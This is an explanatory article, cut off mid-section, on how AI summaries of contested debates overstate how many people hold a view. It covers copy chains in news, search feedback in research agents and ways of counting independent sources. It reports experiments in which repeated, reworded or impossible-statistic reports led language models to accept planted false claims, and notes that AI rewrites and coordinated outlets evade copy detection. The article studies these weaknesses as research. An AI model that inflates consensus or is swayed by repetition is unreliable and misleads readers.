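# Overstated breadth of opinion when AI systems summarize contested debates

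## What it means to overstate how many people hold a view

People ask AI systems about disputed questions, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre or whether a common drug is worth its side effects. These systems are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, and companies offer them as chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A useful answer sets out the competing positions. It often uses phrases like "most experts", "widely seen as" or "critics say" to indicate how popular each one is.

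A breadth claim is a word or phrase for how many people or sources hold a view. The view's prevalence is the share of people or sources in a given group who actually hold it. Overstating breadth means choosing words that imply a larger share than the view's prevalence. Words for amounts, such as "few", "some", "most" and "all", are quantifiers, and a summary has quantifier faithfulness when its quantifiers match the measured prevalence of the views it describes.

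People made vague claims about how many people hold a view long before chatbots did. Hinsdale (2026), in *Climate School Experts on Congestion Pricing's First Year*, wrote of New York's toll on driving into the busiest part of Manhattan that "by most accounts it has been hailed as a smashing success". The accounts could be those of newspapers, transport researchers or drivers, and nobody can check the claim without knowing which.

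Chatbots often appeal to outside authority. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, searched 368,644 real chatbot replies for wording that invokes research, reports, experts or some other authority. They found such wording in 31.9% of the replies and a written-out web address in 1.33%. The 31.9% includes more than claims about how many people hold a view. For example, "according to the agency's official notice" also counts, though it refers to a single document. Still, the two figures suggest that a reader who wonders "which experts?" rarely has a link to follow.

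### Whose opinion the sentence is about

Every breadth claim has a reference group, the set of people or documents it is about, even when the sentence leaves the group unstated. For an AI summary there are four candidates:

- the documents the model read;
- all the documents available on the question, whether or not the model opened them (the candidate pool);
- the experts in the field;
- the public.

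The number of documents that express a view can be much larger than the number of independent sources behind it. Suppose a city proposes a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times, and a user asks a model what people think of it. The model reads 12 documents, of which seven oppose the charge, four support it and one is mixed. Five of the seven opposing documents reprint the same trade association's statement.

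The sentence "most oppose the charge" is true of the documents the model read, since 7 of the 12 (58%) oppose it, but it may or may not be true of the candidate pool. If the pool holds 300 documents, anywhere from 7 (2%) to 295 (98%) of them could oppose the charge. We could narrow that range only if we knew something about how the search engine picked the 12.

The claim that "most economists oppose congestion charges" is probably false, judging by polls of economists. In 2018 the Economic Society of Australia asked its panel whether using more congestion charges, and using the proceeds to lower other taxes, would make citizens better off on average. American economists had answered the same question in 2012 and European economists in 2016, according to the society's *Congestion pricing* (2018). *Overview of poll results by Warwick Davis* reported that 96% of the Australians agreed or strongly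 agreed, with one dissenter, and that the American and European panels also showed almost no disagreement. Any of these economists could still dislike a particular city's scheme, because the question was about a general proposal with a tax cut attached.

For the public, a lot depends on where the boundary runs. In March 2025, 40% of New York State voters wanted the Manhattan toll eliminated and 33% wanted it kept, according to the trend figures in the Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025). Among New York City voters alone the order was reversed: 42% wanted to keep the toll and 35% to remove it, as the trade publication Mass Transit reported in *NY* (2025). So "more New Yorkers oppose the toll than support it" fitted the state and not the city. By June the statewide figures were 44% to 37% for elimination, and in the downstate suburbs 58% to 29%, while a plurality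 in the city still wanted the toll. "Most New Yorkers oppose it" was wrong even for the state, because 44% is a lead and not a majority. (It is not a big lead either. The June poll covered 800 voters, with a margin of error of 4.4 points.)

A model that reads the whole candidate pool may still not learn what the experts believe. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes a case study in which researchers used language models to extract opinions from a large body of papers on high-temperature superconductivity, a field with several competing theories. The overall distribution of opinion scores stayed stable when they reworded the prompt or swapped the model. But the researchers reported that complete consensus was extremely hard to reach even among themselves, and that the pattern of agreement varied between families of materials and shifted over time. Even a repeatable count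 of papers doesn't necessarily show how many physicists hold a view, and it is hard to interpret without a date and a scope.

### What counts as one opinion

The invented example has a second problem, which has nothing to do with documents the model never opened. Five of its twelve documents carry the same statement. Count that statement once and the totals change:

| Position on the charge | Documents | Independent sources |
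|---|---|---|
| Against | 7 | 3 |
| For | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |
| Share against | 58% | 37.5% |

"Most of the documents oppose the charge" is still true, but "most commentators oppose it" is false, because a commentator is a person or body with a view, and only three of the eight oppose the charge. Four support it, but that is exactly half, so "most commentators support it" would also be false. An accurate sentence would be "of eight independent sources, four support the charge, three oppose it and one is mixed".

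The accuracy of a claim about how many people hold a view depends on the noun as much as the quantifier. A model can turn a true sentence into a false one by keeping the word "most" but changing "documents" to "commentators" or "experts".

### Weasel words and the plural

Editors have long used the term "weasel words" for phrases that suggest support without identifying it, such as "some people say" and "researchers believe". Wikipedia asks its editors to avoid these phrases and tag the ones they find. In *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels*, Ganter and Strube (2009) used those tags to train a program that detects sentences containing weasel words. They sorted a large number of the tagged phrases into three types: subjects with no definite number ("some people", "experts", "many"), passive constructions with no believer ("it is believed"), and adverbs such as "often" and "probably". Even with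 written guidelines, four annotators identifying weasel words reached an overall agreement of only 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Weasel words and breadth claims overlap but are not the same. Ganter and Strube classify "probably" as a weasel word, though it expresses confidence rather than how many people agree. "Seven of the 12 documents" is a breadth claim but not a weasel phrase. The phrases that cause trouble are both, because they imply a number without committing the writer to one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, a 2026 classification of slanted writing, includes under "vagueness bias" references to unspecified "experts" or "the people", which add weight to a statement by implying that many others, or others who matter, support it.

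"Critics say" has no quantifier, but the plural still implies more than one critic. Zweig (2009), in *Number-neutral bare plurals and the multiplicity implicature*, studied plurals that have no "some" or "many" in front of them. "John owns dogs" implies that John has more than one dog. But "John does not own dogs" means that he has no dog, and it would be a strange thing to say if he had exactly one. If "more than one" were simply part of what "dogs" means, the negative sentence should be fine in that case. In the title, Zweig calls the plural meaning an implicature, which is an inference that listeners draw from a speaker's choice of words.

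That gives a writer who uses "critics say" for a single critic a technical defence, because the words are misleading but perhaps not strictly false. News organisations don't accept this defence. Reuters' *Standards & Values* forbids its journalists to "cite sources in the plural when we have only one". Vincent's *Teaching Media Sourcing Literacy Through Annotations* has a category for sources quoted as a group, such as "protestors" or "teachers", but only if the journalist witnessed the group or otherwise had access to it.

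The plural "critics" implies separate judgments, so documents that reprint the same statement count as one critic. In the invented example, "critics say the charge will hurt shops" is acceptable as long as at least two of the three independent opponents make that argument. Without the two opposing documents that did not reprint the association's statement, the model would have five opposing documents but only one critic, and the plural would be misleading.

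### Errors that are easy to confuse with this one

A summary can overstate breadth without inventing anything, such as a quotation the trade association never gave or a thirteenth document. Each of the seven opposing documents exists and opposes the charge, so someone could check every citation and still miss that the summary's "most" is wrong. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested AI tools on document-based questions for journalism, makes a similar distinction. The faults it describes were mainly claims that went beyond what real documents supported, for instance one speaker's opinion presented as a general fact.

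Overstating how many people hold a view is different from being overconfident in the view itself. Sales figures could test the claim "The charge will certainly hurt shops", while testing "Most economists think the charge will hurt shops" would take a survey of economists. Either claim can be wrong while the other is right, since majorities are sometimes mistaken. But the two errors reinforce each other. A reader with no time to study the traffic data may reasonably treat expert agreement as evidence, in which case an inflated "most" makes them more confident in the conclusion than they should be.

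False balance is the opposite error, presenting a lopsided question as evenly divided. A familiar example is a broadcast debate on climate change with one scientist on each side, when nearly all climate scientists accept that human activity is warming the planet. A summary would make the same error if it described economists as "split" on the proposition Davis reported, which had 96% agreement and one dissenter. An instruction always to add "but others disagree" therefore can't solve overstated breadth, because it would improve summaries of divided questions but make summaries of lopsided ones worse. A summary has to reflect how common each view actually is.

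### How a model makes a summary

A model can answer from memory, meaning the patterns it absorbed in training, or from documents it retrieves, usually through a search engine. An answer from memory comes with no list of sources to count, and it may rest on less material than it implies. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) points out that, because of paywalls and copyright, a model might know a journal article only from its abstract or from a blog post about it.

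A model with retrieval reads the search results, merges the positions in them into an overall picture, and puts that picture into words. In an ordinary chatbot, the merging and the wording happen together as the model writes. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, argue for settling the collective position first and expressing it in a separate step. In their account, summaries "project a consensus that does not exist" because of how models combine information, not because information is missing. This is plausible for the film reviews they tested, where the model is given the reviews it has to summarise. A model searching the open web can go wrong earlier, by collecting an unrepresentative set of sources.

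Deep research agents do the same work on a larger scale. They are AI systems that search, read many documents and write a long cited report; OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent that can run a search, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets, fetch the full text of a page, or stop. The agent searches and fetches until it has a pool of evidence, then writes. The same definition treats reconciling sources as part of the main difficulty, more so than finding isolated facts. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these systems, includes an initial planning stage in which the agent breaks the request into smaller questions. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the designs as converging on a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

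Researchers often check AI systems with an LLM judge, a language model that grades text or decides whether a claim is true. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), for example, GPT-5 scored other models' answers from 0 to 4 by how well they covered the points in a reference answer. A judge can be good at one task and poor at another. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with human experts. One judge's agreement with the experts was 0.65 on the consistency of summaries, but both judges had negative agreement on fluency. A judge that has to decide whether "most" is accurate therefore needs to be tested on that specific question.

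Overstatement can enter at each step of the congestion-charge summary. The search might return 12 documents that lean further against the charge than the candidate pool does. While reading, the model might count the five reprints as five opponents. When it merges the positions, it might assign the mixed document to the larger side or drop the four supporters as a detail. When it writes the summary, it might describe a charge opposed in 58% of documents as "widely opposed", or call the documents "experts". Even if the model avoids these errors and writes a defensible "many commentators oppose the charge", a reader may still take "many" to mean more than half.

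## Which sources the model reads, and how it counts copies

A model that works from retrieved documents can count only the views in those documents. In the congestion-charge example, the search selected 12 documents from a pool that might hold 300, and five of the 12 reprinted one statement. The model's summary would report seven opponents if it counted each reprint separately, or three if it counted the reprints as one.

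### How early results steer a search

Deep research agents search and read in a loop. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how what an agent has already read influences what it searches for next, which document it opens and when it stops.

Suppose the top result for "effects of a congestion charge" is the trade association's warning about shop closures. The agent may well search for shop closures next. Opponents of the charge write about closures more than supporters do, so the second batch of results leans further against it. After four or five articles with the same message, the agent may stop before it reaches any of the traffic studies. Its summary could then make opposition look broader than it is in the pool.

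Xiao and colleagues observed this feedback in Open Deep Research, a public agent, which they ran in matched pairs. Both runs in a pair had the same question, first query and available documents, but the search tool ranked supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. By the fourth search, the two runs were issuing different queries in 63.9% of pairs and had opened a different sequence of documents in 75.0%. The ranking directly caused some of the difference in documents, so the queries, which the agent wrote itself, are better evidence of feedback.

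Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, found that agents also commit too early on questions with definite answers. They labelled each failed search by the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failures became unrecoverable while the agent was still choosing a direction. Agents that pursued specific candidates but rarely switched between them succeeded only 25% of the time. On GAIA, a more general test of AI assistants, about 6% of failures became unrecoverable that early. Early commitment seems to do the most damage when a question can be approached from several sides, as most policy disputes can. However, neither benchmark measures whether an agent read a balanced set of documents.

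When a subject has very few sources, there may be nothing to balance the first result. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published single pages on subjects with little reliable coverage. They found these pages in 31% of chatbot answers, and only 26.8% of the cited or used content came with a warning.

### Estimating what the whole pool supports

Xiao and colleagues measure how far a search strays from its candidate pool by giving every document a score between −1 and +1, according to which side it supports and how strongly. The target is the average score over the whole pool, and the Opened Mean is the average over only the documents the agent opened. In the invented example, scoring each opposing document −1, each supporting one +1 and the mixed one 0 gives an Opened Mean of (4 − 7)/12, or −0.25. If the 300 documents in the pool split evenly,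 the target would be 0, and the search would have made the pool look more opposed to the charge than it is.

Their correction starts with a prediction for every document, opened or not, and adjusts it using the documents the agent did open:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × the sum, over opened documents, of (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

- **m̄** is the average predicted score across the pool. The predictions use only information available before the search.
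- **Y − m** is the prediction error for an opened document: its actual score minus its predicted one.
- **N × p** is the number of documents in the pool times the probability that the agent would choose this one. With purely random choice it equals 1. In a pool of 300, a document with a 1-in-30 chance has N × p = 10, so its error counts for a tenth.
- **s** is the probability that the search would last long enough to reach this round. Dividing by it makes up for the searches that stopped earlier.
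- **K** is the maximum number of rounds.

Over many searches, a document the agent favours turns up more often but counts for less each time, so every document has the same influence. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the predictions are poor. The estimate from any single search can still be far off, since one rarely chosen document may carry a huge weight. The final version deals with this by moving only part of the way from m̄ to the corrected value (about 55% in the main test) and keeping the result between −1 and +1.

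The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a dataset built from medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies in total. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each ran one four-round search per question under each of three document orders (original, supporting studies first, and opposing studies first), for a total of 1,200 searches. In the table, sensitivity to order is how far an estimate moves between the supporting-first and opposing-first orders.

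| Estimate | Average error | Sensitivity to order |
|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 |
| Correction at full strength | 0.189 | 0.263 |
| Correction at partial strength | 0.158 | 0.148 |

The partial correction cut sensitivity to order by 39% but reduced the error by only 9%. If every study scored either +1 or −1, an error of 0.174 would put the share of studies on each side off by about nine percentage points, and the correction would remove less than one point. The full-strength correction did slightly worse than no correction.

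The errors were much larger with Open Deep Research, which worked on 36 debate topics. After two documents, the Opened Mean was off by 0.573 on average, and in 49% of searches it put the balance in the wrong category (for, against or roughly even). The correction reduced these figures to 0.229 and 31%. But the predictions alone had an error of 0.240, so most of the gain came from having a prediction for every document and little from the probabilities. In a separate test with up to ten rounds, a cruder rule moved the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way towards the average for other questions. Its error was 0.243, compared with 0.310 for the correction.

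The method also requires a full list of the candidate documents, the probability of choosing each one at each round, and the probability of stopping. Xiao and colleagues got these by replacing the agent's search tool with a fixed collection of documents. An ordinary user of a chatbot on the open web sees at most a list of citations, and agents often cite pages they never opened.

Every document must also have some chance of being selected. If some have none, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate, and the range can be very wide. If the search engine could only ever have returned the 12 documents in the invented example, the range would be 2% to 98% opposed, as given earlier.

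The pool average doesn't show how much the agent's own choices skewed its reading, so Xiao and colleagues reran searches with either its choice of documents replaced by random choice or its stopping decision replaced by a fixed ten rounds. Across 4,800 searches, document choice had a fairly consistent effect on a given question from one repeat to the next, with a reliability of about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The effect of stopping had a reliability of only about 0.10. This suggests that document choice pushes the result in a repeatable direction, while the effect of stopping varies mostly by chance.

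All of these tests gave each document equal weight, so a statement reprinted five times would count five times in the pool average as well. Reading all 300 documents would remove the selection problem and leave that one untouched. (The framework does allow for weights that discount duplicates.)

### How models treat copies of one report

Copies are common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. Its detector broke the opening of each article into overlapping runs of five words and linked articles from different outlets that shared most of these runs. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many articles'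 near-copies.

The linked articles formed 12,243 copy chains, groups of reports that repeat one original. Most chains had two outlets, 3,858 had three to five, and 835 had more. When Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the linked pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and eight reproduced a press release. Another 27 were errors, mostly caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages. A chain of five reprints, as in the congestion-charge example, is larger than usual but not rare.

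The same researchers then tested whether language models treat copies as separate confirmations. They wrote false claims about invented people and asked four LLM judges whether each claim was true. The judges saw no report, one report, several identical reports under different outlet names, or three reports with different wording. In one version, a note explained that all the reports reprinted a single wire story. Because the people didn't exist, the judges had little to go on except the reports, and they accepted almost none of the claims without one. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

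| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 wordings | 3 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two small models accepted far more claims with three copies than with one report. Some increase might be reasonable, since an outlet that runs a wire story has at least chosen to run it, but that doesn't justify a jump from 0.06 to 0.71. Both models ignored the note. They also accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so they weren't just adding up reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report, so copies could make little difference.

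Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to follow the note consistently, but it didn't use the note to count sources. It accepted claims backed by one report 64% of the time, so three copies of one story should have been about as convincing. Instead it accepted none of the claims with the copies, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. When three differently worded reports carried a note calling them rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. A false note calling the copies independent didn't raise acceptance. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treats the note as a warning.

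*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similarly mixed behaviour. Agreeing messages moved models less than their number would suggest, which is consistent with some sensitivity to shared sources. But models also weighted a message differently depending on the source it claimed to come from, even when nothing in the text authenticated the claim.

These experiments test whether a model judges a claim to be true, not how it words a summary. A judge that answers "true" after three copies might still write "one agency report says" when asked to describe the coverage. The experiments also use factual claims, whereas a summary of a debate mostly reports opinions. All four judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better. Still, a model that counts three reprints as three confirmations probably won't describe them as one source in a summary.

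Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, come closer to the task of summarizing. They used questions with more than one right answer, such as Michael Jordan's birth year, which is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. One answer always had one supporting document, while the number supporting the other rose from one to three. Llama 3.3 70B had to give both answers, and its accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model favouring the better-documented answer and leaving out the other.

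### Repeated text and the number of sources

Models might be reacting to the number of sources behind a claim or just to repeated text. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) distinguished between these by testing 13 open models on pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, with each table credited to a made-up source. With one table on each side, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts.

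They then gave the social media side more support in three different ways:

- two copies of its table, credited to two different accounts;
- two copies credited to the same account;
- one copy, with both accounts named above it.

When two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the text, every model switched from the government's version to the social media version, and the preference shifted by an average of 34 points on a measure based on answer probabilities. When both copies came from the same account, every model still switched, and the shift was 30 points. When the two accounts shared one table, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government's version. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and adding a second account name had very little effect.

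This partly conflicts with the results of Metales and colleagues, who found that outlet names mattered a good deal. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when they came from three outlets. For phi4, the figures were 62% and 90%. The tasks may explain the difference. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two conflicting answers, while Metales and colleagues asked whether a single claim was true, so a model could decline to accept it. The small models did not reliably count independent sources in either study.

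Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference. Training worked better: Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. People also rate a statement as more accurate after a single repetition, and they often fail to discount reports that share a source.

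### One dissenter against several sources

Repetition can make one voice sound like several. A model can also go the other way and side with one source against several that really are separate. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace message threads in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source, an analyst, could disagree with the other three. The researchers measured the analyst's pull on the model's own estimate as

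(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

which is 0 if the model sides with the majority and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure.

A lone analyst who only stated a number had almost no pull. Adding a plausible description of method moved most models a long way towards the analyst's number, and adding statistics moved them further, even when the statistics were impossible. In one thread, the others put retention at about 82%, while the analyst put it at 49% with a confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, far too narrow for the sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the interval as suspicious in its reasoning but still answered 52–55%, a pull of more than 0.8. Overall, impossible statistics added about 74% as much pull as valid ones. All six models could criticise the same figures when shown the analyst's claim on its own, though most missed the flaw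 in the marketing example, which takes specialist knowledge to spot.

When other sources agreed with the analyst, the presentation had much less effect. Pradhan and Goley warn against drawing strong conclusions from that comparison, because agreement brings the majority's average closer to the analyst's figure and makes their measure less sensitive.

A model estimating a retention rate can reasonably favor an analyst's careful study over three unsupported guesses. But when the task is to report how many sources hold each view, the split is still three to one. A model that confuses the quality of the evidence with the number of sources could describe the analyst's view as the prevailing one, or leave out a minority view because its holder didn't describe a method.

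### Counting independent sources

Source-diversity weighting counts support by independent sources, so copies add no extra support. The simplest version gives each document a weight of 1 divided by the number of documents in its copy chain. In the congestion-charge example, each of the five reprints gets a weight of 1/5 and every other document gets 1. The opposing side totals 5 × 1/5 + 2 = 3 out of 8, the same 37.5% as in the earlier count of independent sources. Keeping one document from each chain and discarding the rest gives the same result.

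Metales and colleagues tested the version that keeps one report per chain. They inserted claims into real news articles, grouped the articles into chains, and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain. Phi4's acceptance rate for copied lies fell from 0.57 to 0.09, while its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved by about as much on lies, but its acceptance rate for true claims fell by 10 points because it had relied on repetition to accept those too. The result for copied lies somewhat overstates the benefit, since the same detector had identified the chains.

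Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Five columnists might each write their own article after reading the same trade association briefing. If r is the average correlation between n sources, from 0 for independent ones to 1 for copies, the effective number of sources is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n independent estimates each have error variance v, their average has variance v/n. If every pair of errors instead has correlation r, the variance of the average is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have that same variance.

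Five sources count as five at r = 0, about 1.7 at r = 0.5 and one at r = 1. If the five opposing articles in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the opposing side would total about 3.7 out of 8.7, or 42%. Its share would be 37.5% if the articles were pure copies and 58% if they were independent.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models classified the same software packages. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, and together they were worth roughly 1.6 independent evaluations. These figures happen to match the numbers above.

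Adding more dependent sources soon adds little information. As n grows, the effective number of independent sources approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.1 it never exceeds ten. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) notes that running 1,000 trials is then almost no better than running 100. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of 16 LLM judges was worth about 4.7 independent ones. Asking a dozen models whether experts agree is therefore a poor substitute for a survey of the experts.

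*Split the Labor* (2026) groups sources with a shared origin and gives each source in a group a weight of 1/(1 + r × (group size − 1)). At r = 1 this matches the other weighting rule, 1 divided by the chain size, and at r = 0 every source counts in full. The paper describes the formula as exact at those two values and an interpolation between them. It had not yet tested the rule for forming groups or estimated r from data.

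How much an extra source adds depends on how the sources came to agree. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates exact values for a simple model in which each source issues three reports. Three agreeing reports count as 3 independent reports when there is no dependence, 1.70 and 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and 1 when they are verbatim copies. At the weaker intermediate level, the second report adds 0.53 and the third only 0.18. The correlation formula also makes each further report add less, but the decline is more gradual. With r set to give the same total of 1.70, the second report would add 0.45 and the third 0.25.

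The amount of evidence a group of sources provides is also different from the number of people who hold a view. Two economists who trained in the same department and read the same papers may have highly correlated opinions, but a claim about "most economists" should still count both. The correlation formula is about evidence, so it suits a question like "how strongly do these sources support the conclusion?" For a headcount, merging documents makes sense only if they express one person's or organisation's view. Even documents with identical text may need to be counted separately. If five business groups each sign and publish the same open letter opposing the charge, a copy detector finds one chain, but the headcount should be five.

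### What copy detection misses

All of these weights depend on grouping the copies correctly. Metales and colleagues found that their text-matching detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints, such as those missing the first line or agency credit. In the example, the detector would have to link four reprints to the earliest one. If each has a 92% chance of being linked, and misses are independent, there is about a 28% chance that at least one is missed. If one is missed, the tally becomes four against, four for and one mixed, which turns a plurality in favour of the charge into a tie.

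Text matching does not catch reworded copies. Metales and colleagues had three language models each rewrite 200 articles while keeping every fact and name, and the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. An AI-written version of the trade association's statement would therefore count as a new opponent.

They had more success comparing the names, dates and figures in two articles, since independent reporting usually adds new ones. Their test flags the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details (and any quotations) are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports, but it caught 74% when phi4 also made up a few details. It recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that shared a source with another article, because journalists who rework a press release tend to add names and numbers too. The test would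 therefore treat most of the columnists who read the association's briefing as independent.

Coordinated outlets are harder still to detect. If two of them agree to push the same false claim and each writes its own article, there is no copy to find. In the test with real articles, showing one report per chain left phi4's acceptance of such claims almost unchanged, at 0.61 compared with 0.62. A rule that accepted any claim backed by two separate chains let through 99% of them. Metales and colleagues suggest that stronger defences should use evidence from outside the text, including how closely one article followed another and who owns each outlet, though a model that reads only the articles has no ownership records.

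## How a mix of opinions becomes one overall statement

Even if the search returns a fair sample and the model groups every copy correctly, the model still has to merge conflicting opinions into one overall statement. This means choosing a direction (for, against or mixed) and how much space to give each view.

### Direction and room

Imagine that a city receives 100 independent comments on its congestion charge, 60 for and 40 against. Depending on the merging rule, the same comments can produce quite different summaries:

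| Merging rule | Summary | What a reader learns about the 40 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Report the larger side | "Positive" | Nothing |
| Call any split closer than 65/35 "mixed" | "Mixed" | They exist, and might be the majority |
| Report the larger side and mention dissent | "Positive, though some disagree" | They exist, but could be 5% or 45% |

The first summary makes support look broader than it is by leaving the opponents out. The third is better, but it would fit a 95/5 split just as well.

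Only a headcount can justify the word "most", but overall tone also depends on how strongly people feel. If the 60 supporters are lukewarm (+0.3 each on a scale from −1 to +1) and the 40 opponents are angry (−0.8 each), the average is −0.14. A model that goes by overall tone would call the response negative, although most commenters support the charge.

A summary can correctly show which side has more support and still give each side the wrong amount of space. Suppose it has room for three arguments and the model picks the most common ones. If supporters of a proposed charge make three arguments, with 20 people behind each, and opponents make eight, with five people behind each, all three places go to supporters. The opponents are left out because they object for many different reasons.

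Merging summaries in several rounds can further distort the balance of opinion. If the 100 comments are split into ten batches, each with six supporters and four opponents, every batch summary might be "mostly positive". A model that then merges these summaries could easily write "overwhelmingly positive". *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett, 2022) found that repeatedly summarizing long sets of reviews produced more generalized and less faithful selections of viewpoints than the first round did. The error can also inflate a minority. In one of the paper's hotel summaries, a single guest's complaint about having to drive everywhere became the view of "a few reviewers". Newer models can read much more text at once, so they need fewer rounds.

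Some systems merge opinions before a language model writes the summary. *Nutribullets Hybrid* (Shah, Yu and colleagues, 2021) used fixed rules to label nutrition findings. If any two studies disagreed about the same food and condition, the label was "contradiction". Anyone can check such a rule, but it gives a 60/40 split and a 99/1 split the same label. More recently, Aghaebe and colleagues use formal methods to merge opinions outside the model, while *REFER* (2025) gives the model the frequency of each opinion.

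### Film reviews and medical trials

If a model merges opinions properly, its summary should change when the mix of opinions changes. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) tested this on film reviews and medical trials.

The film reviews came from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that publishes the percentage of critics who liked each film along with a short summary by its staff. DeYoung and colleagues had models summarize the reviews, scored the tone of each summary with a separate program, and compared the tone with the site's percentage. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if tone matches the percentage perfectly. GPT-4 scored 0.808, ahead of the staff's summaries (0.697) and the other models (0.158 to 0.611). Its summaries were about four times as long as the staff's, which may have helped its score.

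They then took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10%, 20% and so on of the positive reviews while keeping all the negative ones, and also did the reverse. GPT-4's fit dropped to 0.457, below that of several much smaller models. In general the models responded too little to the changes. The tone of their summaries tended to jump between high and low, and only after a large change in the reviews. Such a summary could read the same for a 60/40 split of opinion as for an 80/20 split.

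DeYoung and colleagues speculate that one reason the fit got worse may be that the models had memorized the original summaries in training. If so, GPT-4's first score partly reflected memorized information about famous films, and the edited sets of reviews were a fairer test of merging.

The medical test used systematic reviews from the research network Cochrane. Each review pools all the trials of a treatment. GPT-4's summaries matched the pooled result on whether the treatment had a significant effect 64% of the time. The researchers then removed trials from 139 reviews with conflicting evidence so that the pooled result should flip, and the match rate was 53%. However, the program that read the summaries was unreliable, as its reading of the human-written summaries matched the pooled result only 68.6% of the time.

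The order of the inputs also affected the summaries, though it shouldn't. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the same inputs up to 100 times and found that the tone of the film summaries changed. For some sets of medical inputs, the summary reported a significant effect in one order and no significant effect in another. GPT-4 was among the more consistent models.

As a remedy, the researchers generated five varied summaries, estimated the balance of the inputs with a separate model, and kept the summary closest to that balance. This raised the fit of PRIMERA, a model built to summarize several documents, from 0.608 to 0.749. GPT-4 barely improved, from 0.808 to 0.814. For the medical reviews, the target was a majority vote of the trials, and the system gave no summary if none of the candidates agreed with the vote. Two of the models produced no summary for 35.5% of the reviews.

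A majority vote among trials suits a claim about how many found an effect, but it is a poor way to judge whether the treatment works, because it counts a trial with 50 patients as much as one with 5,000. Matching the overall tone of the sources is also limited, because a mildly positive summary fits a film with 60% approval whether or not it mentions the critics who disliked it.

### Newer tests of mix and order

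In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) varied the mix of arguments they gave models on 107 disputed issues. A model received no arguments, arguments from one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both, and then had to choose a side. They ran each setup 90 times per issue. They tested five models on every issue and four more on the ten most divisive.

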